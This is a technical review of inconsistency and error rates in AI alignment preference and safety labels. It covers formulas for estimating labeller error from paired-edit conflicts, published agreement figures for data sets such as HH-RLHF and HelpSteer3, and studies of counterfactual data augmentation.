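Lyu and Rahmani gave the same language model the rules in plain English and had it judge the responses directly. Its choices reversed 93 of the 443 rule-based preference labels. When two labels differ, an auditor can trace the rule-based one to a topic, a fact or a rule and dispute that part, but the direct judge left no such record. The reversals also affected the models trained on the labels. Those trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 45.6% for those trained on the judge's labels. This result cannot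 establish which labels were correct.

### Conflicts worth keeping

People sometimes choose different labels even when the edit, the labellers and the rule are all sound. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls this "human label variation" and avoids "disagreement" because that term implies that the views cannot all be right. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves "error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, misread instructions or a technical fault. It warns that developers who treat every split vote as an error will erase real differences in what people value.

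Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of split votes in two collections of preference pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The most common was response length, which played a part in 38% of the cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. About a fifth involved an ambiguous prompt. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a kind of database). One response described itself as a reliable server, and the other displayed a command prompt. Both are fair readings, so two labellers could choose different responses without either being wrong. Mistakes in a response played a part in 14% of the cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

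*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* concludes from this work that less than a quarter of the split votes are purely annotation errors. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues assigned the causes by reading the pairs, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.6. If a labeller clicked the wrong button when choosing between a long response and a short one, a reader would probably have attributed the split to length. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked the annotators themselves and found many slips among what looked like differences of opinion. But disagreement remained even after the annotators had withdrawn their errors, with an average of 1.5 different labels per sentence pair.

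Whether to keep conflicting labels depends on the labelling rule. If the rule favours short answers, a labeller who chooses the long one has made an error, however many people share that taste. If the rule doesn't cover length, both choices can stand. When one person gives opposite labels to two paraphrases of the same request, differences between people can't justify the conflict, though a change of mind in the meantime can.

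One way to preserve disagreement between annotators is to store the share of votes each response received. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each response. If two people prefer response A, one prefers B and one calls it a tie, A gets 2.5 votes out of 4, so the label is 0.625 in favour of A. Keeping every vote as a separate training example may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models this way, and the models still scored one response clearly higher on pairs that had divided the annotators.

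### From conflicts to an error rate

The following calculation applies only to pairs where the rule settles the correct labels. Suppose that two labels are possible, that each recorded label has the same probability e of being wrong, and that errors are independent. A pair then conflicts if exactly one of its labels is wrong. The first can be wrong and the second right, or the reverse, so the conflict rate is

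d = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

The formula is the same for both kinds of edit because a pair with two wrong labels passes the check in each case. The labels still match after a paraphrase and still differ after an edit that should change the label.

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

The equation has a second solution, 1 − e, which describes labellers who are usually wrong. Both solutions give the same conflict rate, so the auditor has to assume that labellers do better than chance.

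For example, if 180 of 1,000 pairs conflict, d is 0.18. The square root of 1 − 0.36 is 0.8, so e is (1 − 0.8)/2, or 0.10. We would expect 810 pairs with two correct labels, 180 with one error and 10 with two errors, for a total of 200 wrong labels out of 2,000. The error rate is a little more than half the conflict rate because the 10 pairs with two errors don't conflict.

When there are three or more possible labels, two wrong labels can also conflict. If e is the error rate, the conflict rate after a paraphrase lies between 2e(1 − e) and 2e(1 − e) + e², so estimating e from 2e(1 − e) alone gives a slightly high result. For graded ratings, where the size of an error matters, auditors need a different measure.

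The pairs must also be a random sample. Song and colleagues used neighbouring records to select pairs that looked contradictory, so putting those pairs' conflict rate into the formula would greatly overestimate the error rate of the whole data set.

### Correcting for bad edits

Let v be the share of pairs whose expected relation is wrong. With two labels, the true relation for those pairs is the opposite of the expected one. A pair with exactly one wrong label will therefore pass, and every other pair will produce a conflict. If bad edits do not affect how often labellers make mistakes, the observed conflict rate is

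(1 − v)d + v(1 − d) = d + v(1 − 2d).

The corrected rate is d = (observed rate − v) / (1 − 2v). If 5% of the relations are wrong in the example, d is (0.18 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 0.144, and the estimated error rate falls from 10% to about 7.8%. About 43 of the 180 conflicts, nearly a quarter, would then come from bad edits without any labelling error, even though bad edits make up only 5% of all pairs. Auditors should therefore not estimate v from the conflicts alone, because the estimate would be too high.

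The estimate also has sampling error. With 1,000 independent pairs and no bad edits, the 95% interval for a conflict rate of 18% runs from about 15.6% to 20.4%. Putting both ends into the formula gives an error rate between 8.5% and 11.5%. If exactly 5% of the edits are bad (v = 5%), the error rate is between 6.3% and 9.4%.

But v is also an estimate. If reviewers found ten bad edits in a sample of 200, the true share could easily be from 2% to 8%. With the same 180 conflicts, the error rate would be 9.2% if the share were 2% and 6.4% if it were 8%. The uncertainty about the edits is almost as large as the uncertainty from sampling the pairs, so checking a few hundred more edits may be more useful than labelling more pairs.

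### Several edits of one pivot

The interval is too narrow if the 1,000 pairs come from 200 pivots with five edits each. The five comparisons for each pivot all use the same pivot label. If that label is wrong, it will conflict with every correctly labeled edit, so one mistake can produce five conflicts.

When 10% of labels are wrong, the correlation between two conflicts that share a pivot is about 0.39. The variance of the conflict rate is then 1 + 4 × 0.39, or about 2.6, times what it would be with independent pairs. The 1,000 comparisons contain about as much information as 390 independent ones, and the interval for the error rate widens, running from 7.7% to 12.5%.

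Auditors can avoid the problem by using one edit per pivot. If they want several edits per pivot to test different clauses, they can compute the interval by resampling whole pivots, each with all its edits, instead of single pairs.

### Unequal error rates

Labellers may also make more errors on one kind of request than on another. An overcautious labeller might mislabel 2% of the requests that deserve "refuse" but 18% of those that deserve "comply". *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that joint errors must then be calculated separately for each correct label, because multiplying the overall error rates gives the wrong answer.

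If half the pivots deserve each label, the overall error rate is 10%, and the simple formula predicts an 18% conflict rate for any edit. But paraphrases will conflict 16.7% of the time, and edits that should change the label will conflict 19.3% of the time. If the two error rates are a and b, the conflict rates differ by (a − b)², here 0.16² or 2.6 points. A gap between the two conflict rates can therefore be a sign of overcautious or overly permissive labelling, although a difference in edit quality could also cause it.

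Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) proved in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* that the two rates can be estimated separately from agreement among groups of up to three similar examples, provided that similar examples have the same correct label. Checked paraphrases should meet this condition, but neighbours found by embedding often will not, as with the requests about one's own account and a flatmate's account.

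Individual labellers can differ as well. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, show that three labellers are enough to find each one's error rate without any correct answers, if their errors are independent and they do better than chance. Let aᵢⱼ be the share of items on which labellers i and j agree. Then

1 − 2e₁ = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)].

If the first two labellers agree on 86% of items, the first and third on 77%, and the second and third on 74%, the right-hand side is 0.9. The first labeller's error rate is therefore 5%. The same calculation gives 10% for the second and 20% for the third.

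### Errors that occur together

The most doubtful assumption is independence. The same person may have labelled both versions, or two people may have had the same training. Let r be the correlation between the two errors. The probability that both labels are wrong rises from e² to e² + re(1 − e), and the conflict rate becomes

d = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r).

| Correlation r | Conflicts per 1,000 pairs if 10% of labels are wrong | Error rate implied by 180 conflicts |
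|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 10.0% |
| 0.25 | 135 | 13.9% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 23.5% |

If the errors in the two labels have a correlation of 1, both labels are always right or wrong together, and the audit finds no conflicts however many labels are wrong. Symbolic Preference Labeling is vulnerable to this because the verdicts on both responses in a pair depend on the same reading of the request. If the model misreads the request, both verdicts may be wrong.

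The correlation r depends on the edit as well as the labeller. If a labeller marks every request as one to refuse, r is 1 after a paraphrase but −1 after an edit that should change the label, so every pair made with the latter edit conflicts. Both kinds of edit can miss shared errors. For example, if a software fault swapped "chosen" and "rejected" throughout a batch of preference pairs, all the labels would be wrong but the checks would still pass.

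Agreement rates alone do not determine error rates, even with more labellers. Two labellers give one agreement rate but three unknowns, namely their two error rates and the rate at which both are wrong. Three labellers give four agreement rates but seven unknowns. Platanios and colleagues choose the solution in which the errors are as independent as possible, and on their two data sets the estimates were within a few percentage points of the true error rates. If the labellers trained together, this choice could hide the shared bias that the auditor is looking for.

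People who know the rule well can measure the error rate directly by labeling a random sample of the original examples without seeing the recorded labels. If they found that 15% of labels were wrong, while the audit found an 18% conflict rate and no bad edits, the error correlation r would be about 0.29. The formula for independent errors would have given an error rate of 10%, which is a third too low.

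## How much inconsistency has been found in alignment data

Published figures for doubtful labels range from 1.4% to 48%, mostly because researchers measured different things. Some compared two people's choices, and some asked the same person twice. Others had people check a sample of AI labels, or trained a model and counted the labels that differed from its predictions. Only one of the figures below approximates a conflict rate, and it is based on three pairs of prompts.

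| Evidence | Data | Labelled by | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | InstructGPT comparisons | contractors | how often two labellers choose the same response | 72.6% for training labellers, 77.3% for a separate group |
| Human agreement | HH-RLHF | crowd workers | how often researchers make the same choice, on about 320 pairs | about 63% |
| Human agreement | HelpSteer3 | recruited annotators | weighted kappa, after removal of outlying scores | 0.890 |
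| Human agreement | HelpSteer3 | recruited annotators | how often one annotator sides with others who all agree | 96–100% |
| Repeat labelling | pairs testing an assistant's use of memory | study participants | how often the same person prefers the same response three days later | 68.0% |
| Repeat labelling | PluriHarms | study participants | how often one person's ratings of two equivalent prompts differ by over 30 points in 100 | 16.7% |
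| Human review | grammar corrections | AI judges | how often the AI label matches a human consensus | 77.4% if the judges were unanimous, 57.9% if they split |
| Human review | a safety data set in *GSPR* | GPT-4 | agreement with people on 500 safe/unsafe labels | over 90% |
| Trained model | HH-RLHF | crowd workers | estimated share of reversed labels | about 25% |
| Trained model | HH-RLHF | crowd workers | labels flagged by error-finding software | 38.97% |
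| Trained model | SHP | Reddit users, through votes | same software | 47.77% |
| Trained model | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | same software | 6.09% |
| Trained model | HelpSteer | people | same software | 3.58% |
| Trained model | PKU-SafeRLHF | people and a model | same software | 1.44% |

### Agreement between people

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. About 40 screened contractors compared its responses. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Guessing between two responses would give 50% agreement. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all the disagreement, because researchers in an earlier study of summaries, which the paper cites, agreed with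 one another only 73% of the time.

Agreement was lower for HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time. The sample was about 320 pairs, so the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 68%. Bai, Jones and colleagues also suspect that the sample was poor, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

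The way Bai and colleagues collected the data probably lowered agreement too. They let workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Bai and colleagues also selected workers for the quality of their writing, not their labels, and did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

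The 63% agreement rate does not show who was wrong. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the workers' labels would be wrong. If both groups made errors equally often and independently, the conversion formula gives an error rate of about 25% for each. If many of the pairs had no right answer, both rates would be lower. There is some evidence that random slips caused part of the disagreement. The largest reward model, trained on the workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Training on many labels averages out random slips but would preserve a bias that most workers shared.

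Agreement of 63% between two equally popular options is a kappa of only 0.26. HelpSteer3's kappa is much higher, at 0.890, but the two figures aren't comparable because HelpSteer3's is weighted and Wang and colleagues had already removed the most discordant scores.

### Stronger preferences in HelpSteer3

The same filter affects a more recent test by Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026). In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, they asked whether a strong preference from some annotators predicts that another annotator will choose the same response. They hid one annotator's score and kept the case only if all the remaining annotators preferred the same response. They then averaged the strength of those annotators' scores, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), and checked whether the hidden score favored the same response.

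| Average strength of the remaining scores | Hidden scores | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The gap between the weakest and strongest groups was 3.65 points, with a 95% interval from 2.98 to 4.32. The gap was similar, at 4.2 points, in a larger portion of the data with 57,566 hidden scores.

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger scores predict more reproducible choices, but warn that this holds only where the remaining annotators agree. However, the filter would produce this pattern even if the original annotations didn't show it. It left only three scores per pair, at most two points apart. Suppose two annotators both scored a pair 2. Someone who preferred the other response would have scored it −1 or lower, at least three points away, so the pair would not be in the data. A dissenting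 score could remain only if it was −1 and the other two were both 1, the weakest score. Agreement in the two stronger groups therefore had to be 100%.

A fair test would need the scores from before the filter. Little disagreement remains in the published scores. About 118 of the 7,165 hidden scores disagreed with the others for the same pair, so about 5% of the pairs have a dissenting score.

There is less evidence about HelpSteer2, because Song and colleagues audited only pairs that already looked contradictory. Khorasani and colleagues' record counts show that 22% of HelpSteer2's training pairs are ties, compared with 5.6% in HelpSteer3. They removed the ties before training, a common step that also removes many of the pairs a second labeller would be most likely to judge differently. The remaining pairs in each data set included one that compared a response with itself, so any label preferring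 one response over the other is wrong.

### Asking the same person twice

People sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments, which differences in taste between people cannot explain. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected preferences between responses that differed in how they used what an assistant remembered about the user. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 57% and 77%. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been between a slight preference and none.

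Even so, this is no higher than the agreement between different labellers in the InstructGPT data. The tasks were different, but the result suggests that much of the inconsistency in labels might remain even if one person did all the labelling.

A repeat rate of 68% can arise in very different ways. Leaving ties aside, we would expect it if people leaned towards one response in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, or if they were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a labeller who chooses one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They would exclude or give less weight to answers from people who have no opinion, which survey researchers have found people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. One round of repeats cannot separate the two cases. Several repeats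 of each pair could, because people who chose at random on some pairs would split evenly on those and be consistent on the others.

For safety labels, Ghafouri and colleagues also measured what happens when the least consistent raters are removed. In PluriHarms, this reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, so not all of the 18.6% is due to inconsistency. The change in the averages is more informative, because it suggests that the inconsistent raters differed systematically from the others. If their ratings had merely been erratic, the high and low ones would mostly have cancelled out. This does not show whose ratings were right.

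### Two model-based estimates for HH-RLHF

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, estimate that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are reversed. They trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, with a DPO variant called Hölder-DPO. Let σ be the probability that the model gives to a recorded choice. Ordinary DPO adjusts the model most strongly for the labels with the lowest σ. Hölder-DPO multiplies each adjustment by σ^γ, so a label with a very low σ has almost no effect. The method assumes that the model will then learn from the correct labels and give the reversed ones a σ close to zero.

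With γ set to 2, as in the study, the estimated share of reversed labels simplifies to

1 − m₁m₂ / m₃,

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the averages of σ, σ² and σ³ over all the pairs. If σ is 0.9 for three-quarters of the pairs and 0 for the rest, the estimate is exactly 25%.

The formula can overestimate the share of reversed labels when some pairs contain two almost equally good responses. Suppose every label is correct, but half the pairs are this close. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.5 in those pairs and 0.9 in the others, the estimated share of reversed labels is 13%. The estimate is zero only when the model is equally confident about every label.

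Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method on data in which they had reversed a known share of the labels. The first test used film reviews and kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, which removed the close calls. The estimates were accurate until 20% of the labels were reversed, then levelled off. When the true share was 40%, the estimate was 24% with γ at 2 and 44% with γ at 8. The second test used a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, in which GPT-4's responses had replaced poor ones. The estimates there were almost perfect, perhaps because GPT-4's responses were easy to tell from the others. The original HH-RLHF does not have those responses. Its 25% estimate could be too high because of close calls, or much too low because the estimates level off.

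*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports the higher figure, 38.97% (125,334 of 321,600 samples). This is the share of samples flagged by Cleanlab, a software library that finds labels that conflict with a trained classifier's confident predictions. The paper's own optimal-transport method did not produce the figure.

HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the paper's count of 321,600 samples. The paper defines a sample as a prompt with a single response and its score, so it seems to have split each pair into one sample labelled good and one labelled bad. It does not explain the conversion. Halving the 38.97% would not correct for this, because reversing the label on a pair makes both resulting samples wrong.

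Splitting a pair into separate samples discards the comparison. One labeller might correctly prefer a slightly technical explanation of rainbows to one that says rainbows are painted on clouds, while another correctly prefers a simple explanation to the technical one. After the split, the technical explanation is labelled good in one sample and bad in another. A classifier that sees one response at a time cannot match both labels, although neither labeller made a mistake.

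The other data sets fit this explanation. SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and Cleanlab flagged 47.77% of the samples in SHP, close to the 50% of labels that a classifier would contradict by guessing. In the three data sets with rates below 7%, each response or conversation had its own rating, so no comparison was lost.

Even though it saw both responses, an ordinary reward model trained by Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) in *Two Minds Better Than One* matched only 68% of the labels in HH-RLHF's test data. Cleanlab's 39% is not far from the 32% that this model didn't match. Both figures mainly measure how hard the labels are to predict, and correct labels on close calls are hard to predict too, not just wrong labels.

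### AI-labelled and safety data

Labels can also be easy to predict but wrong, so when Cleanlab flags few labels, they are consistent but not necessarily correct. This matters most for data labelled by a model. Cleanlab flagged 6.09% of UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored each response from 1 to 10. If GPT-4 consistently scored long responses too high, a classifier trained on its scores would do the same, and Cleanlab would flag the few long responses that GPT-4 had correctly marked down.

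The paper also reduced each rating to high or low before training its models. If it did so before running Cleanlab, many errors would have disappeared. A response that deserved 9 and received 7 would get the same label either way if both scores were above the cut-off. The same applies to the 3.58% for HelpSteer, where people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, and to the 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set with severity levels from 0 to 3.

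*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for mislabelled pairs by comparing the recorded labels with scores from another source, such as an AI judge or a reward model. This can reveal a bias that only the original labeller has, but not one that both sources share.

Human review avoids this problem, but the published samples are small. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), AI judges chose between competing corrections of ungrammatical text. Four people then judged 50 pairs on which the AI verdict was unanimous and 50 on which it was split two to one. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the AI label 77.4% of the time for unanimous verdicts and 57.9% for split ones. The first percentage can only be 24 out of 31, so the people reached no consensus on 19 of the 50 pairs with unanimous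 AI verdicts. With so few pairs, the difference between the two percentages could be due to chance.

Agreement was higher in the *GSPR* audit of GPT-4's safety labels. But judging whether a prompt is safe is easier than judging which of two acceptable responses is better, and a data set of mostly obvious cases would show high agreement even if the labeller handled the difficult ones badly. *PluriHarms* asked people for a rating out of 100, and its results were much less stable.

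### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to have edited or paraphrased examples from an alignment data set and then sent them back to its labellers. The closest work differs from such an audit in at least one important way:

- Ghafouri and colleagues compared one person's ratings of equivalent prompts, but they found the prompts in existing data, and only three pairs were truly equivalent.
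- Wu and colleagues edited preference pairs systematically, but the pairs came from a benchmark and the labellers were reward models.
- Lu and colleagues had people judge pairs of situations that called for different replies, but they were checking a new test set.

The time needed to write edits is unlikely to be the reason, since Gardner and colleagues could write theirs quickly. Until someone does this, the figures above cannot show how often labellers overlook a change that matters. If all of a data set's labellers ignored a clause that permits help at the owner's request, they would still agree with one another, give the same labels when shown the same items again, and produce labels that a classifier could easily predict.

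### What range is defensible

Papers on training methods often put the share of corrupted preference pairs at 20% to 40%. Zhang, Jing and colleagues credit three earlier studies for this range, and Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, credit one of the same three. Neither paper measured it. The range is close to the 23% to 37% of pairs on which people disagreed in the InstructGPT and HH-RLHF data, but a disagreement is not necessarily an error. The evidence supports narrower claims, which depend on the kind of data:

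| Kind of data | Defensible claim |
|---|---|
| Human preference pairs without heavy filtering | Two people disagree on about 23–37% of pairs. If every pair had a right answer and errors were independent, 13–25% of labels would be wrong. |
| HH-RLHF | Roughly 15–25% of labels are doubtful. |
| Human preference pairs after strict filtering | Few visible disagreements remain, but this does not establish the error rate. |
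| AI-labelled preference pairs | There is no reliable general error rate. |
| Safe/unsafe labels on prompts | Disagreement with people was below 10% in one audit of GPT-4's labels. |
| Fine-grained harm ratings | Large reversals by the same person occur, but the evidence is too thin for a general rate. |

The range for HH-RLHF is a judgement based on three imperfect sources. The lower end comes from the random samples that Song and colleagues gave to an AI arbitrator, which marked 15% to 20% of the labels as wrong. The upper end comes from Hölder-DPO and from the 63% agreement, assuming that researchers and workers were equally likely to make errors. The true rate could be higher if the workers made most of the errors. The 38.97% figure should not count as an estimate of the error rate.

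### Where labels are least consistent

The best-supported finding is that people label close calls less consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people were less consistent when they had first called a response only "slightly better", and so used only the "much better" pairs to test its models. Zhang, Jing and colleagues followed each pair through several rounds of training and found a group on which the model's predictions stayed close to random. When they read these pairs, they found that many contained two responses that were hard for people to tell apart. Bai and colleagues had already left out every comparison with the weakest available preference, so the 63% agreement for HH-RLHF does not include the pairs that the workers found closest.

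There is also good reason to suspect conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues collected the two kinds of data separately, asking workers for the more helpful response in one and the more harmful response in the other. They believe this made it difficult to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. Fujisawa and colleagues read the pairs their method had rejected and found many in which a model should refuse the request but both responses gave information. A labeller could choose the more useful response or the less dangerous one, and the workers had no written rule for deciding between them. Developers also differ on which aim takes priority. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, while the arbitrator that Song and colleagues used put harmlessness first. But nobody has published separate conflict rates for requests where the two aims clash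 and requests where they don't.

The evidence on length is weaker. *Diverging Preferences* linked response length to around 40% of split votes, which shows that people disagree about how long a response should be, but not that they label long responses less consistently than short ones. Long conversations do not seem to be much of a problem in HH-RLHF. Bai and colleagues' reward models were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation, but their accuracy hardly changed after that.

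## Adding counterfactual examples to a training set

An audit with contrast sets produces new labelled examples as well as a list of conflicts. Developers can use those examples for counterfactual data augmentation, which adds edited copies of training examples to the training set, labelled to fit the edits. This is meant to stop a model from relying on words that merely happen to occur with one label.

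Suppose a safety data set contains 100 requests that mention a password. Most are about breaking into accounts, so labellers have correctly marked 90 of them "refuse". A model could do well on this data by refusing whenever it sees the word. The developer then edits each request so that the right label flips but the word "password" stays:

| Requests that mention a password | Refuse | Comply | Share marked "refuse" |
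|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Edited copies | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the combined data, the word gives no clue to the label, and neither does anything else the edits leave unchanged, including patterns the developer never noticed. But whatever an edit adds can become a new clue. If the editor turned all 90 refusals into "comply" by adding "She asked me to", those words would always appear with the label "comply". A model might then help someone get round a suspension because the request ended with those words.

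Nearly all the research on this method is about classifiers of film reviews and sentence pairs, and most of it dates from 2019 to 2024. The models used were much weaker than today's, so the older results are better evidence of how augmentation works than of how much it would help now.

### Reviews rewritten to reach the opposite verdict

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit examples instead of labelling them. They drew 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative, after leaving out the longest fifth. Two workers revised each review, with instructions to make the opposite label fit, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In one review, "worst ever scenes" became "wildest ever scenes" and the rating rose from 3 stars to 8. Other workers put quotation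 marks around praise to make it sarcastic.

The researchers read every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They dropped 60 reviews because neither revision was acceptable. That left 2,440 reviews, each paired with one revision, and 1,707 of these pairs went into the training set. Two workers revising the same review usually edited different places. Both changed only about a quarter of the places that either had changed.

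The other task used SNLI, whose sentence pairs describe photographs. The label records whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Workers aimed for each of the two other labels twice, once by editing only the premise and once by editing only the hypothesis, so each original pair had four edited versions. For example, a premise about students in a lecture hall implies "Students are indoors" but contradicts the edited hypothesis, "Students are on the soccer field". Three other workers checked the label of every edited pair. The researchers decided the cases that weren't unanimous and discarded about 9% of the data.

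Workers earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the study cost $10,778.14 in total. In pilot tests, revising a review took about five minutes, and revising a sentence took about four.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained several models on different mixtures of original and edited reviews. The table shows the accuracy of a Bi-LSTM (an older kind of network that started with no knowledge of English) and BERT (which had already learned from a large amount of text).

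| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM: original | Bi-LSTM: edited | BERT: original | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 edited | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

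Trained only on original reviews, the Bi-LSTM classified edited reviews little better than chance. Training on both original and edited reviews fixed this. The larger training set doesn't explain the improvement, since training on 3,400 original reviews barely helped. For BERT, replacing half of those 3,400 reviews with edited ones raised accuracy on edited reviews by 9 points and lowered it on original reviews by 1.7 points.

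Simpler models that give each word a weight show some of what the edits corrected. After training on the original reviews, these models treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. The workers had no reason to change the genre, so both words stayed in the edited copies with the opposite label and no longer helped predict whether a review was good or bad.

The same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews, so the models may have partly learned how those workers write. BERT could tell an edited review from an original 77.3% of the time. Reviews and posts from other sources are a fairer test. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 85.1% after training on 1,700 original and 1,700 edited reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on 3,400 originals. Training on the mixed set also raised its score by 4.1 points on Yelp and 3.6 on Twitter. Across five models,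 the mixed set gave better results in 14 of 15 such comparisons.

The results for sentence pairs were more mixed:

| BERT's training pairs | Original | Premise edited | Hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 1,670 original with all their edits (8,300 in total) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

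Adding counterfactual edits to the training set raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points compared with adding an equal number of original examples. Even training on 500,000 originals gave lower accuracy on those premises. But adding the edits lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs by 4.3 points.

The edits also made it harder to predict labels from the hypothesis alone, a well-known shortcut in a task where the label depends on both sentences. A Bi-LSTM given only the hypotheses predicted 60.2% of the labels correctly after training on 8,300 original pairs, but only 44.0% after training on 8,300 pairs that mixed original and edited examples. Workers had kept each original hypothesis while changing its premise, so the same hypothesis now appeared with all three labels.

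### A comparison with ordinary new examples

People who can edit examples can also write new ones, so the practical question is which is the better use of their time. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on three sets of sentence pairs:

- the 1,700 original pairs from the earlier study;
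- those pairs with all their edits, 8,300 in total;
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn afresh five times.

The models were tested on MNLI, which has the same three labels but takes its premises from ten varied sources of text. Models trained on the augmented set did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than those trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On most tests of specific skills, training on the augmented set and training on the ordinary pairs gave similar results.

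The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This doesn't change the correct label, but it adds the word "not", which is correlated with contradictions in SNLI. Models trained on the augmented set did worse on this test than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened a link between negative words and contradictions already present in the originals.

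They also counted the distinct four-word strings in each set. The ordinary pairs contained 60,200 and the augmented set only 42,500, because an edited copy repeats most of its original. They conclude that edits have no obvious advantage as training data if writing one takes as long as writing a new example. They still recommend edits for testing, which is how contrast sets use them.

The two studies are compatible. Training on edited examples clearly helps with other edited examples, and in the first study it also helped with reviews from other websites, but it showed no advantage on new kinds of sentence pairs. For alignment data, this suggests that a developer should compare adding 1,000 edited requests with adding 1,000 carefully labeled new ones, not with adding no data.

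### Why partial edits can do harm

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the disappointing results with a simple mathematical model. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor can make the hypothesis contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the label flips while the number of children stays the same, so a model trained on the data may learn to ignore numbers.

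In the mathematical model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has relevant features xᵣ, which always depend on the label in the same way, and misleading features xₛ, whose link with the label may disappear outside the training data. On average, xᵣ equals yμᵣ and xₛ equals yμₛ, with random variation around both. An edit adds a vector z to the example and flips its label:

(x, y) → (x + z, −y)

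A perfect edit adds −2yμᵣ to the relevant features and leaves the misleading ones unchanged. The relevant features then look like those of an ordinary example with the label −y, but the misleading features still look like those of one with the label y. The misleading features' correlation with the label in the edited copies therefore cancels their correlation in the originals, so a linear model fitted to all the data gives them a weight of zero.

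The trouble is that any relevant feature that the editor leaves alone cancels in the same way. Suppose there are three features. When the label is 1, the verb has an average value of 0.5, the number 0.87 and a misleading feature 1. When the label is −1, the signs reverse. If the random variation has a variance of 1, fitting a linear model by least squares gives these weights:

| Training data | Verb | Number | Misleading feature | Error on new data |
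|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| With edits to both verb and number | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
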